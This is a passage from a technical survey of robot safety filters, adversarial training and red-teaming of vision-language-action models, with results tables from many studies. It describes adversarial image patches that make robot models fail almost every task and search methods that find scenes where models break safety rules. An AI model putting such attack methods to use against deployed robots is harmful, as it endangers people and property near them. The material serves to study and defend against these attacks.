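Adding a rule takes one image, but the initial labelling is more detailed than for the Skittles filter. Training the similarity network took 300 labelled runs, and calibration took another 4,000 labelled images, with labels calculated from the objects' positions in the image. For spills, somebody would first have to decide what makes two spills similar. The method also works only for rules whose images resemble the world model's training data.

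### Labels from vision-language models

Nakamura and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, could mark the failures instead of a person. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai tested eleven such models in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (August 2026). They used 500 moments from simulated runs, each shown from an outside camera and the arm's wrist camera. Half were failures, in which the robot was touching or had knocked over an object it was prompted to avoid. The simulator supplied the correct answers. The table shows four of the models.

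| Model | Overall accuracy | Failures recognised | Safe moments recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 75.8% | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 60.6% | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |

Gemini had the highest accuracy of the eleven models but missed 43.6% of the failures, so a classifier trained on its labels would be taught that those failures are safe. False alarms would also be a bigger problem in ordinary recordings, where failures are rarer. If one frame in twenty showed a failure, about 62% of the frames Gemini marked as failures would be safe. Spills may be easier for these models to detect than brief contacts, because the sweets stay on the table, but Tabbara and colleagues did not test this.

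The researchers judged the labels too unreliable for their own filters and used distances from the simulator instead. They trained one filter to follow written rules such as "avoid the milk box". In a grasping task with camera images, it reduced the collision rate from 76% to 46% but also reduced the success rate from 100% to 40%. A version that received the exact positions of the objects collided just as often, so better labels and vision would not be enough to make this filter reliable.

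### Safe actions that the filter rejects

A filter that rejected every command would prevent every spill, so an evaluation should count rejected safe actions as well as failures. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian measure how many safe actions a latent forces a filter to reject in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026). They group similar latents and actions into cells and call an action hazardous if it makes a collision unavoidable. Their measure, the overlap, is the share of safe actions that fall in cells that also contain a hazardous one.

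Suppose one cell contains eight safe actions and two hazardous ones, and another contains ten safe ones. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject the whole first cell to catch both hazards. That also rejects 8 of the 18 safe actions, an overlap of 44%. Mootz and colleagues prove that no such filter can reject a smaller share of the safe actions without accepting a recorded hazard. Real filters can do better because they can distinguish between actions in the same cell.

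They compared three ways to use the safety labels in training. The Skittles filter uses them to train a classifier on top of a finished world model. Seo and colleagues' filter uses them while training the world model itself. The third option is to train a separate encoder on the labels and leave the world model unchanged.

The test was a simulated maze in which a planner steers a ball past walls and a randomly placed block. Each encoder received camera images and the ball's position and speed. An action was hazardous if the ball hit something during it or while braking afterwards. The simulator checked this for 3,000 runs of random actions. Mootz and colleagues calibrated all three filters to miss about 2% of hazards.

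| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions rejected | Block hazards missed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the finished world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Training of the world model | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 48% to 7%. The other two filters led to fewer collisions still, largely because they often stopped the ball.

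The world model performed poorly because its latent did not represent the block, although the block was visible in the images. Mootz and colleagues showed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, where the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The classifier on the finished world model did not distinguish the two scenes in any pair, while the filter with the separate encoder distinguished them in 86% of pairs. A world model trained to predict its own next latent can do so well without representing the block.

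This also illustrates the weakness of an average guarantee described in the previous section. The classifier on the finished world model stayed within its 2% limit on missed hazards overall, but it missed 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block.

Besides where the labels entered, the filters differed in two ways. The separate encoder had a different network architecture and also learned to predict how long braking would take. All the results come from one maze and one world model, and nobody has measured the overlap for the Skittles filter. That filter's encoder was already trained and did not change, so it could not have lost information about the sweets in the way the maze encoder lost information about the block.

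### Why no proof covers these filters

The Skittles filter combines a world model, a classifier and an approximation of V. All three are learned, and any of them can be wrong. Nakamura and colleagues say these combined errors leave the filter without a formal guarantee. Even an exact solution of the Bellman equation would guarantee safety only if the world model and the classifier were correct. A verifier also could not check the solution by splitting the latent space into boxes, because DINOv2 describes each camera image with 98,304 numbers, while the stability proofs in earlier sections covered at most eight variables.

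A proof about the latent would not automatically apply to the real robot. Mootz and colleagues cite a result by Lutkus and colleagues that a barrier function on the latent keeps the real system safe if it leaves two margins. One is proportional to the world model's prediction error, and the other accounts for real states that share a latent but differ in how safe they are. Calculating either margin requires the true state, which for a bag of sweets would include the position of every sweet.

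Statistical guarantees can cover parts of a filter. Seo and colleagues' calibration covers only the detection of unfamiliar steps. Mootz and colleagues come closer to covering a whole filter, because braking reliably keeps their ball safe once the filter rejects an action. They can therefore limit the average probability that a single step makes a collision unavoidable. But they calibrated this limit on random actions, so it may not hold for the actions a planner chooses.

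## Vision networks trained on rendered errors and perturbed images

A person had to mark the spills by hand for the Skittles filter. Generating training images with a program can avoid this work. The program can render a whole scene and label it using the position of each object, or it can slightly change an existing photo and keep the photo's label. The second method assumes that the change doesn't affect the correct label, which is not always true.

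### Rendered road scenes

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) applied the counterexample loop to squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars in road images. The renderer pastes pictures of 36 car models onto 35 road backgrounds. Fourteen numbers specify the features of each scene, including the background, the cars and their positions, the brightness and the contrast. Since the renderer places the cars, it can compute the correct boxes. A person only has to mark, once per background, where cars may stand and how large they should look there.

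The program searches over these 14 numbers instead of pixels, so every counterexample is a recognisable road scene. A scene counts as a counterexample if the network's precision (the share of its boxes that match a car) or its recall (the share of cars it finds) is below 75%. No scene has more than three cars, so missing one car is enough to bring recall below 75%.

The team compared four ways to choose scenes:

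- uniform random sampling;
- a Halton sequence, which spreads points more evenly than chance;
- the cross-entropy method, which moves the search towards places where it has already found failures;
- random sampling with a minimum distance between counterexamples.

After training on 1,500 random scenes, the network had 98% precision and recall on other random scenes. For each method, the team then collected 1,500 scenes where the network failed, added half to the training data and kept the other half for testing. For comparison, they tried ordinary augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing training images. The table gives averages over five test sets of held-out counterexamples.

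| Images added to the training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 71.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies | 64.9% | 76.2% |
| Counterexamples, uniform | 74.5% | 86.3% |
| Counterexamples, Halton | 76.1% | 85.0% |
| Counterexamples, cross-entropy | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| Counterexamples, minimum distance | 75.0% | 86.0% |

Training on counterexamples raised precision by 14 to 16 percentage points, about three times as much as ordinary augmentation did. But the test set was built only from images the original network had failed on, which left a lot of room for improvement. On ordinary random scenes, precision rose from 98.5% to at most 99.7% over three rounds of retraining.

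The comparison also favours counterexamples because ordinary augmentation adds no new scenes. Training a network on 750 new random scenes would have shown how much of the gain came from choosing failures, but the team did not do this. Only about 1% of random scenes were failures, so that set would have contained about eight failures.

Finding enough counterexamples took longer in each round of the loop, rising from 6 hours in the first to 14 in the second and 26 in the third. Dreossi and colleagues gave up on the fourth round after more than 50 hours. They call this growing difficulty an informal measure of assurance. It suggests that failures became rarer, though some may remain.

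Retraining did not reliably fix old failures either. In each round the team trained four networks with different numbers of counterexamples, and the training data for later rounds still included the earlier counterexamples. On held-out counterexamples from the first round, precision ranged from 76% to 82% for the first round's networks and from 71% to 84% for the third round's.

### Error tables

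The program records every counterexample in an error table, with one row per failure and one column per feature of the scene. An engineer can search the table for recurring combinations of features. Among 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. Dreossi and colleagues conclude that the network does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. They do not say how common this combination is among all random scenes, so their conclusion is better treated as a hypothesis, which an engineer could test by rendering more such scenes.

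For numerical features such as brightness, the paper uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the failing scenes vary most. If a feature has a large weight in that direction, the network fails over a wide range of its values, so the feature probably matters little. The paper explains large weights this way, but in one example it treats a large weight on a car's position as evidence that the network is sensitive to position.

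The tables still helped to find failures. Restricting the search to the recurring combinations found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 scenes, compared with 103 for uniform sampling. Sampling with the Halton sequence found 287 without a table, so spreading the samples evenly gave most of the gain. Training on 250 images from the restricted search gave an average precision of 77.8% on four of the test sets, while 750 images from uniform sampling gave 78.3%. Labelling rendered images takes almost no effort, but needing a third as many images would matter if people had to label them.

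A detection error is dangerous only if it makes the vehicle do something wrong. *VerifAI* (Dreossi, Fremont et al., 2019) therefore put the detector inside a simulated car and searched for scenes in which the car broke a specification. In one scene, the network failed to detect traffic cones in front of an orange car, so the simulated car changed lanes too late and crashed. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) used the same software on an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a runway, and found conditions in which the aircraft strayed from the line or left the runway. Retraining on these cases eliminated several kinds of failure, but not all.

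### Training on the worst small change

Rendering requires a model of everything in the scene. Adversarial training needs only labelled photos. It replaces the usual training objective with

min over θ of (1/n) Σ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for the network's weights, xᵢ is a photo, yᵢ its label and L the size of the error. The change δ may alter each pixel value by at most ε, usually counted in steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The inner maximum is the largest error that any such change can cause, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. In practice, a few steps of a gradient search like PGD approximate the maximum. People can hardly notice a change of ε = 8, which is about 3% of the scale.

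Such small changes can matter because an image contains so many pixels. Suppose a network multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. If every weight is 0.001 or −0.001, changing one value by one step moves the sum by 0.001, but changing every value by one step in the right direction moves it by about 197. Adversarial training therefore makes a network rely less on large numbers of faint cues. Some of those cues are useful, which may be why accuracy on normal images tends to fall.

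### A robot that follows gestures

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) studied how much this loss matters for a robot. Their wheeled robot follows a person who switches it on and off with gestures. A network classifies each camera image as "enable", "disable" or no command. The team trained the network on 1,825 images with three values of ε, then counted the misread gestures that wrongly switched the robot on or off in seven test scenarios.

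| ε | Accuracy on perturbed training images | Accuracy on normal validation images | Misread gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal training) | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

With three possible answers, 32.5% is no better than guessing. The network trained with ε = 2 therefore lost accuracy on normal images without becoming robust. One likely reason is that the team retrained only the network's last few layers, so the layers that extract features from the image could not adapt.

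A second network drives the robot. It turns 541 distances from a laser scanner into one of seven commands. For this network, Lechner and colleagues replaced the small neighbourhoods around training examples with large sets of scans. In each set Dⱼ, something is within 20 centimetres in a given direction ahead, and the label zⱼ allows any command except driving forward. Training minimises

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ(1/k) Σ max over x in Dⱼ of L(f(x), zⱼ),

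where k = 240 is the number of sets and λ weights safety against normal accuracy. The program computes a certified bound on each maximum, so it can prove that the finished network never drives forward for any scan in these sets.

The team trained three certified networks. At level 1, a scan belongs to a set only if three neighbouring laser rays are shorter than 20 centimetres. At level 2, one such ray is enough. Level 3 also raises the limit on the other rays from 3 to 4 metres, so the sets contain more scans.

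| Training | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Certified, level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Certified, level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Certified, level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

An altered scan could make the normally trained network drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The certified networks provably cannot make that mistake, but they were worse at getting through gates and hallways. Wrong labels did not cause this, because driving forward is wrong in every one of these scans. Part of the reason may be that the sets allow any combination of distances on the remaining rays, so the networks must also handle many scans that no real room would produce.

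### Larger networks and newer training methods

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer techniques had reduced the accuracy lost through adversarial training. The techniques included larger networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of small squares) and adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. They trained 456 networks for three tasks.

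In a driving simulator, most normally trained networks completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions, which the training data covered. With large values of ε, no adversarially trained network could drive safely even in those conditions. Adversarial training also led to more crashes in autumn and at night, which were missing from the training data, so robustness to small pixel changes did not carry over to these new conditions. For the laser scanner, networks with up to 16 times as many weights reached at most 78.7% accuracy with certified training, just below the 80% that the team considers necessary on the real robot.

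The team concludes that the loss of normal accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness "by an order of magnitude". Their introduction compares the loss only with the few percentage points that the newer techniques recovered, and the gesture results fit this narrower claim better. In the table, "perturbed accuracy" is the share of validation images that the network still classified correctly after a gradient search with ε = 8. The last column comes from newly collected images.

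| Network | Training | Perturbed accuracy | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | Normal | 0.8% | 94.1% |
| ResNet50 | Normal | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial, ε = 8 | 60.7% | 51.8% |
| Large vision transformer | Normal | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| Large vision transformer | Adversarial, ε = 8, with weight perturbation | 89.7% | 88.9% |

ResNet50 became more robust but lost 42 points of normal accuracy. Adversarial training with weight perturbation did not measurably reduce the large vision transformer's normal accuracy compared with normal training of the same network. Its normal accuracy was 5 points lower than that of the best normally trained network, but its accuracy on perturbed images was 89 points higher. This transformer, the largest network with the most advanced training, was thus an exception to the overall verdict in 2022. Lechner and colleagues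 expected that still larger transformers might close the gap.

### When the old label becomes false

The min-max objective assumes that every input within ε of a training example has the same correct label as that example. This is usually true of photos, because changing each pixel slightly does not turn one object into another, but it can easily be false for other inputs.

Suppose a robot has to tell from the position of a person's wrist whether the person is assembling something or reaching for a new part. The true boundary is at 0.50 on some scale. The training data contain one recording at 0.47, labelled "assembling", and one at 0.53, labelled "reaching". With ε = 0.05, the objective requires "assembling" everywhere from 0.42 to 0.52 and "reaching" everywhere from 0.48 to 0.58. No network can satisfy both requirements between 0.48 and 0.52. Each requirement extends 0.02 past the true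 boundary, where its label is wrong.

Liu and Liu (2021), in *Data Efficient Human Intention Prediction*, ask a person to check such labels. Their method, iterative adversarial data augmentation (IADA), uses a verifier to find the smallest change to each training example that alters the network's answer:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖∞ subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

If x′ is very close to x, it keeps the old label. If it is further away than a threshold d, a person labels it. In the wrist example, suppose the network's boundary is at 0.51. Starting from the recording at 0.47, the verifier returns a point just beyond 0.51. The old label is "assembling", but the person answers "reaching", and training on that answer moves the network's boundary towards the true one. If the person had confirmed the old label, the point would have shown that the network changes its answer too early. Either answer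 is useful for training if it is correct.

Labels from the person stay in the data permanently, and the verifier can start new searches from those points. The program discards the unchecked labels before each new search, so a false label has only a temporary effect.

The first experiment used a network with 32 hidden neurons to infer, from the last third of a second of wrist movement, what a person building with Lego was doing. *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems* (Liu, 2023) includes results from an earlier version of the paper in which adversarial training kept all the old labels.

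| Training | Accuracy after 500 passes | Accuracy after 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.0% | 81.6% |
| Adversarial, old labels kept | 82.5% | 58.5% |
| IADA | 82.5% | 92.0% |

Training on adversarial examples with their old labels was therefore worse than leaving those examples out. The normal network reached 85.9% after 1,000 passes before it began to overfit, so the fairest estimate of IADA's gain is about 6 points rather than 10. In a second task, a robot had to recognise from camera images when a person wanted to be handed a tool. IADA reached 90.9%, compared with 86.5% for normal training.

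Liu and Liu say their method takes significantly more training time and human effort than other methods, but they do not report the number of labels in their main results. In the Lego experiment, each search could start from up to 5,000 examples. With a search every 500 passes, the program could have produced as many as 50,000 new points, which would take a person 69 hours to label at five seconds each. The threshold d reduces that number, but it relies on nearby points sharing a label, which is least reliable close to the true boundary. The method also depends on the person always knowing the correct label, which may be optimistic for a slightly altered third of a second of wrist movement.

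*On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (2025) also uses a verifier to generate adversarial examples, aiming to reduce the number of labels people have to supply. Its tests use standard datasets rather than robots.

### Fine-tuning the eyes of OpenVLA

OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot actions. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, showed that a specially designed patch in the camera's view can make it fail almost every task. As a defence, they retrained only the visual encoder. With E₀ as the original encoder, E as the new one, v as an image and v′ as the same image with a patch, training minimises the average of

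½‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖².

The first term keeps the output for clean images the same. The second trains the new encoder to produce the same output for a patched image as the original did for the clean one. The labels are the original encoder's outputs, so nobody has to supply correct actions. These labels can be wrong, because a patch may cover an object that the robot needs to see. Xu and colleagues warn that training on such images could make the encoder worse.

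The table gives average failure rates on four groups of simulated tasks.

| Patch in view | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Existing attack on the actions in general | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| Existing attack on the arm's direction of movement | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| The team's own attack | 100% | 65.8% |

The paper reports that failure rates fell by 19.1% and 36.0% under the two existing attacks and rose by 1.6% on clean images. These figures are percentage points, and the table gives 1.5 for the last. In relative terms, failures fell by about a fifth under one attack and by more than a third under the other. The reductions under attack were 13 to 24 times as large as the increase on clean images. The robot still failed most tasks under every attack, and on the longest tasks the existing attacks caused failure in 97.4%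 and 86.7% of runs.

The perturbations are also quite different from Lechner's. A patch can have any colours and covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, or 5% of its area, so it is easy to see. Lechner's perturbations can change every pixel, but by no more than 3%. An encoder that learns to ignore a patch may still be vulnerable to faint changes across the whole image, so these results alone cannot overturn the earlier conclusion.

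Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, improved on this defence with the same amount of training data. They noticed that patches draw the network's attention away from the gripper and the target object. They therefore also trained the parts of the network that produce actions to attend to the same places in a patched image as in the clean one. In simulation, the average failure rate under their own patch attack fell from 100% to 28.6%, with performance on clean images preserved. On a real arm, the success rate under attack rose from 23% to 65%, with 100 trials per condition.

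Some newer defences leave the network unchanged, partly because retraining it takes a lot of computing. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) looks for internal signals associated with a patch and suppresses them only while it detects an attack. Suppressing them all the time made the robot much worse at its normal tasks. *RECLAIM* (2026) cleans up the suspicious part of the image before the network processes it.

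### Small perturbations in a large robot model

A closer comparison with Lechner's work comes from Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*. They trained π0, another vision-language-action model, with worst-case image noise of up to 8 steps out of 255, which was also the largest value in Lechner's experiments. They also trained it against disturbances such as blur, rotated images and reworded instructions, while keeping the demonstrated action as the label. At each training step, the program chooses the kind of disturbance ω with the highest value of

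r(ω) + α√(log n / n_ω),

where r(ω) is how much ω has increased the error, n is the number of steps so far, n_ω is how often the program has chosen ω, and α is a constant. The formula favours disturbances that do a lot of harm but still gives rarely tried ones a chance.

A separate part of the training adds worst-case noise, within a fixed limit, to the demonstrated actions. This deliberately makes the labels slightly wrong to prepare the robot for inaccurate motors.

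| Training | Success, no disturbance | Average success under 17 disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Original π0 | 96.0% | 62.6% |
| Randomly chosen input disturbances | 94.8% | 61.8% |
| Worst-case input disturbances | 94.9% | 71.7% |
| Worst-case input and action disturbances | 95.5% | 76.6% |

Training on the most harmful disturbances raised success by 9 points, while training on randomly chosen ones did not help on average. Most of the counterexample studies in earlier sections lack this kind of comparison between hard and random data.

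On a real arm, robust training also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. With 25 demonstrations of one task, the robust method succeeded in 92.5% of trials with disturbances, compared with 37.5% for the original method. Even with 100 demonstrations, the original reached only 65%.

These results weaken the earlier conclusion. Guo's method raised robustness by 14 points and lowered normal performance by only half a point. One possible reason for the difference is that Guo's and Xu's methods both keep a separate training term for clean data, whereas Lechner's image training used only perturbed images. Large pretrained networks may also cope better with adversarial training, as the results for Lechner's largest transformer suggested.

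However, Guo and colleagues tested mostly random disturbances, while Lechner searched for the worst change to each image. Guo's results show that adversarial training can make a robot more reliable under everyday disturbances with little downside, but not that the robot can withstand a worst-case change to every pixel. The conclusion still holds for the small networks and datasets that Lechner used.

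Robots also need to withstand larger changes. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that robot models are most vulnerable to a different camera angle or starting position, which changes the image by far more than 3% per pixel. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), current models kept only 50% to 65% of their normal success rate under a range of disturbances, and 33% on average when something blocked the view. One model's success rate fell from 95% on clean images to 50%, and another's fell from 94% to 58%, so tests on clean images are a poor guide to robustness.

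### Proofs about one image at a time

None of the three teams that retrained vision-language-action models attempted a proof. Lechner's accuracy figures for perturbed images come from a gradient search, so they aren't proofs either.

For smaller networks, a verifier can prove that no change of up to ε alters the answer for a given image, and training on adversarial examples can make this easier. With the earlier version of IADA, the average change needed to alter the network's answer for images of handwritten digits rose by 107%. But Liu points out that such proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of sampled images, while a robot needs the right answer for every image it might encounter. The proof for Lechner's laser-scanner network covers every scan in the specified sets, including any unlike those in the training data. This was possible because the rule about obstacles within 20 centimetres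 applies directly to the sensor readings, whereas nobody can write down a similar rule for which combinations of pixels show a car.

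## Robot manipulation models fine-tuned on scenes where they often fail

A vision-language-action model (VLA) can fail when pixels in its camera image are altered, or when somebody moves a bowl or the camera. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) present Q-DEG, a method that searches a simulator for physical changes like these that make the VLA fail, then trains the VLA on its own successes in the changed scenes. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the simulator can check whether the robot completed its task. But the model learns nothing from a scene where it never succeeds, and a robot can do damage while completing a task.

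### Searching for scenes that are hard in different ways

Q-DEG starts from LIBERO-Spatial, a standard set of ten simulated tasks in which an arm picks up a particular bowl and puts it on a plate. A list of 25 numbers describes each scene and controls changes that often degrade VLAs' performance, such as shifts in the objects' positions or the camera's pose.

Changing these numbers can produce a scene that no longer matches its instruction. Suppose the robot has to pick up the bowl between the plate and the ramekin, and the search moves that bowl to the far side of the plate. A failure there would not be evidence about the robot's ability. A repair step therefore corrects each proposed scene to match its instruction. The VLA then attempts the task in that scene four times, and the share of failed attempts is the scene's estimated failure rate.

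Searching only for failures tends to return many versions of the same one, so quality-diversity search looks for the best example of each of many kinds. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation* (2024) reviews its use in finding rare failures in human-robot interaction. Q-DEG classifies scenes by the VLA's internal activations, which it compresses from between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers to two that identify a cell in a grid. Two scenes that look alike therefore count as different if the network processes them differently. The two numbers preserve only about half of the variation in the activations.

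The search algorithm, CMA-MAE, draws scenes from a bell-shaped distribution over the 25 numbers. Each cell of the grid stores a threshold t, and a scene with failure rate F scores F − t. If the score is positive, the cell's threshold rises to

(1 − α)t + αF, with α between 0 and 1.

The algorithm then shifts the distribution towards the highest-scoring scenes. Suppose α is 0.1 and every threshold starts at 0. If the robot fails three of its four attempts at the first scene in a cell, that scene scores 0.75. After four scenes with that failure rate, a fifth in the same cell scores only 0.49, less than the 0.5 that a scene in an untouched cell would score if the robot failed half its attempts. The search therefore moves on to other kinds of scene while still favouring those where the robot often fails.

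*Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same group, searches over the wording of instructions instead of scenes.

### The model's own successes as labels

Q-DEG keeps a scene for training only if the four attempts include both a failure and a success. For each scene it keeps, the VLA learns to imitate the shortest successful attempt. Zhao and colleagues add 10% of the original training data to limit forgetting.

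The VLA has already produced every action it learns from, so training can only make its occasional successes more frequent. In DAgger, by contrast, an expert provides actions that the learner would not have chosen. If a scene's true success rate is p, Q-DEG keeps the scene with probability 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴, because it discards scenes where all four attempts succeed or all four fail. For p = 10%, all four attempts fail with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, so Q-DEG discards about two out of three such scenes as useless.

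| True success rate | No success in four attempts | Scene kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 4% |
| 5% | 81% | 19% |
| 10% | 66% | 34% |
| 25% | 32% | 68% |
| 50% | 6% | 88% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 34% |

More attempts per scene would recover some of the discarded scenes, but fewer scenes could be tried with the same number of runs. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, finding at least one success in 95% of scenes takes 29 attempts per scene. Zhao and colleagues allowed 3,200 simulated runs per search, enough for 800 scenes with four attempts each or 110 scenes with 29. If every scene had a 10% success rate, the first option would yield about 275 demonstrations and the second about 105. Four attempts are therefore a sensible choice for collecting many demonstrations. However, those demonstrations come mostly from scenes the model has already partly learned, since a scene with a 50% success rate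 is more than two and a half times as likely to be kept as one with a 10% rate.

Models may sometimes succeed in many scenes where they appear to always fail. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) ran unmodified VLAs 50 times on each task and estimated how often at least one of k attempts succeeds. The average rose from 33% for one attempt to 92% for 32. If every task had a 33% success rate, 32 attempts would almost never all fail, so the remaining 8% must come from tasks where success is very rare or impossible.

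Successful runs in scenes where the model often fails have to come from another source. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) rewords the instruction until the model does something useful, then uses those runs for reinforcement learning. On some tasks this produced successes where adding noise to the actions produced none, although random paraphrases worked no better than noise. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) leave the VLA unchanged at first and train small specialist controllers by trial and error to correct its actions. They then train the VLA on the specialists' runs. A person could also demonstrate the task, but Q-DEG is meant to avoid that cost.

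### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Zhao and colleagues tested three VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT (a faster successor to OpenVLA) and two relatives of π0 (π0-FAST and π0.5). They compared three ways of finding hard scenes: Q-DEG, small random changes to the default scenes, and CMA-ES, a search that rewards only failure. They gave each method 3,200 runs and set aside a fifth of the hard scenes it found for testing. The table gives success rates over 50 attempts at each default task and four at each hard scene.

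| Model | Fine-tuned on | Default tasks | Hard random scenes | Failure-only scenes | Q-DEG scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Nothing further | 96.8% | 29.2% | 27.9% | 54.8% | 52.2% |
| π0-FAST | Random scenes | 68.6% | 39.4% | 38.5% | 51.3% | 49.4% |
| π0-FAST | Failure-only search | 82.6% | 37.8% | 24.8% | 36.9% | 45.5% |
| π0-FAST | Q-DEG | 89.6% | 48.7% | 29.8% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
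| OpenVLA-OFT | Nothing further | 96.2% | 56.3% | 45.8% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Random scenes | 94.8% | 82.3% | 52.5% | 50.8% | 70.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Failure-only search | 86.7% | 68.8% | 48.3% | 55.6% | 64.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Q-DEG | 93.8% | 78.1% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 79.2% |
| π0.5 | Nothing further | 98.4% | 77.4% | 55.0% | 38.0% | 67.2% |
| π0.5 | Random scenes | 85.6% | 78.0% | 49.4% | 61.8% | 68.7% |
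| π0.5 | Failure-only search | 93.6% | 83.3% | 69.2% | 70.5% | 79.1% |
| π0.5 | Q-DEG | 95.6% | 88.1% | 58.0% | 81.8% | 80.9% |

Q-DEG gave the highest average for all three models, but its lead over failure-only search on π0.5 was less than two points. It also had the advantage of being tested on some scenes from its own search. On the other two methods' hard scenes, it came first in three of six comparisons. If a test set contained 100 scenes, its 400 attempts would leave a margin of error of about five points either way, so small gains such as π0-FAST's improvement from 54.8% to 56.1% could easily be chance.

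Failure-only search found about as many usable scenes as Q-DEG for two of the models, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. Zhao and colleagues blame this lack of variety for the weaker results. The methods produced different numbers of demonstrations, so the table compares them at equal simulation time rather than with equal amounts of training data.

The random scenes in the table are all close to the default ones. When Zhao and colleagues sampled each of the 25 numbers uniformly from its whole range, the same budget yielded an average of 0 usable scenes for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5. The weaker models failed almost every attempt, which left little or nothing to imitate. For π0.5, however, training on the uniform samples raised the average to 75.7%, a gain of 8.5 points without any search, compared with 13.7 points for Q-DEG.

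For the real-world test, Zhao and colleagues built simulated copies of two tasks for a Kinova arm and trained π0.5 on 40 manually collected simulated demonstrations of each. They then searched for hard scenes with 832 simulated runs per method and trained again. The real arm attempted each task 20 times with each of four models. An attempt succeeded if the gripper moved around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes. The arm did not have to carry the bowl.

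The original model often moved to an empty area beside the bowl, and the model trained on failure-only scenes often ended up on another side of it. The Q-DEG model reached the right bowl more consistently. Twenty attempts are enough to detect only large differences, since a model that succeeded in ten of them could have a true success rate from 27% to 73%.

### Completing a task and causing harm

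Q-DEG's simulator checks where the bowl ends up, but not what the arm knocks over on the way. The shortest successful run may even cut through an obstacle. Common benchmarks share this gap. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) describes a simulated household task in which a robot can drop a knife on the floor and still get full credit. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) recorded a successful run with a dangerous spike in contact force that ended within one control step. *OopsieVerse* (2026) scored completion and damage separately over 30 runs per task, and found that Nvidia's GR00T model frequently caused damage in tasks it completed.

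In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search directly for harm. They add one object to an ordinary LIBERO scene, such as a knife on the rim of the bowl or a wine bottle in the arm's path, and leave the instruction unchanged. They define the harm in advance with a rule. Some rules forbid a single event, such as gripping the knife, while others forbid repeated knocks or a dangerous sequence, such as turning on the stove and putting a book on it.

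People built the 135 starting scenes, at three to five minutes each, and checked that a careful robot could still do the task. A program then runs the VLA and finds the point x* where the gripper came closest to the added object, or closed nearest to it if the rule concerns gripping. It moves the object from its position p to

p + α(x* − p)/‖x* − p‖,

where α is one centimetre, or less if the full step would make objects overlap. The program repeats this up to ten times, until the VLA breaks the rule. The table sorts the outcomes for four of the six models.

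| Model | Task completed, rule broken | Task not completed, rule broken | Rule not broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 36.1% | 28.8% | 35.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 46.8% | 43.7% | 9.5% |
| π0 | 57.6% | 35.6% | 6.8% |
| π0.5 | 63.6% | 31.9% | 4.6% |

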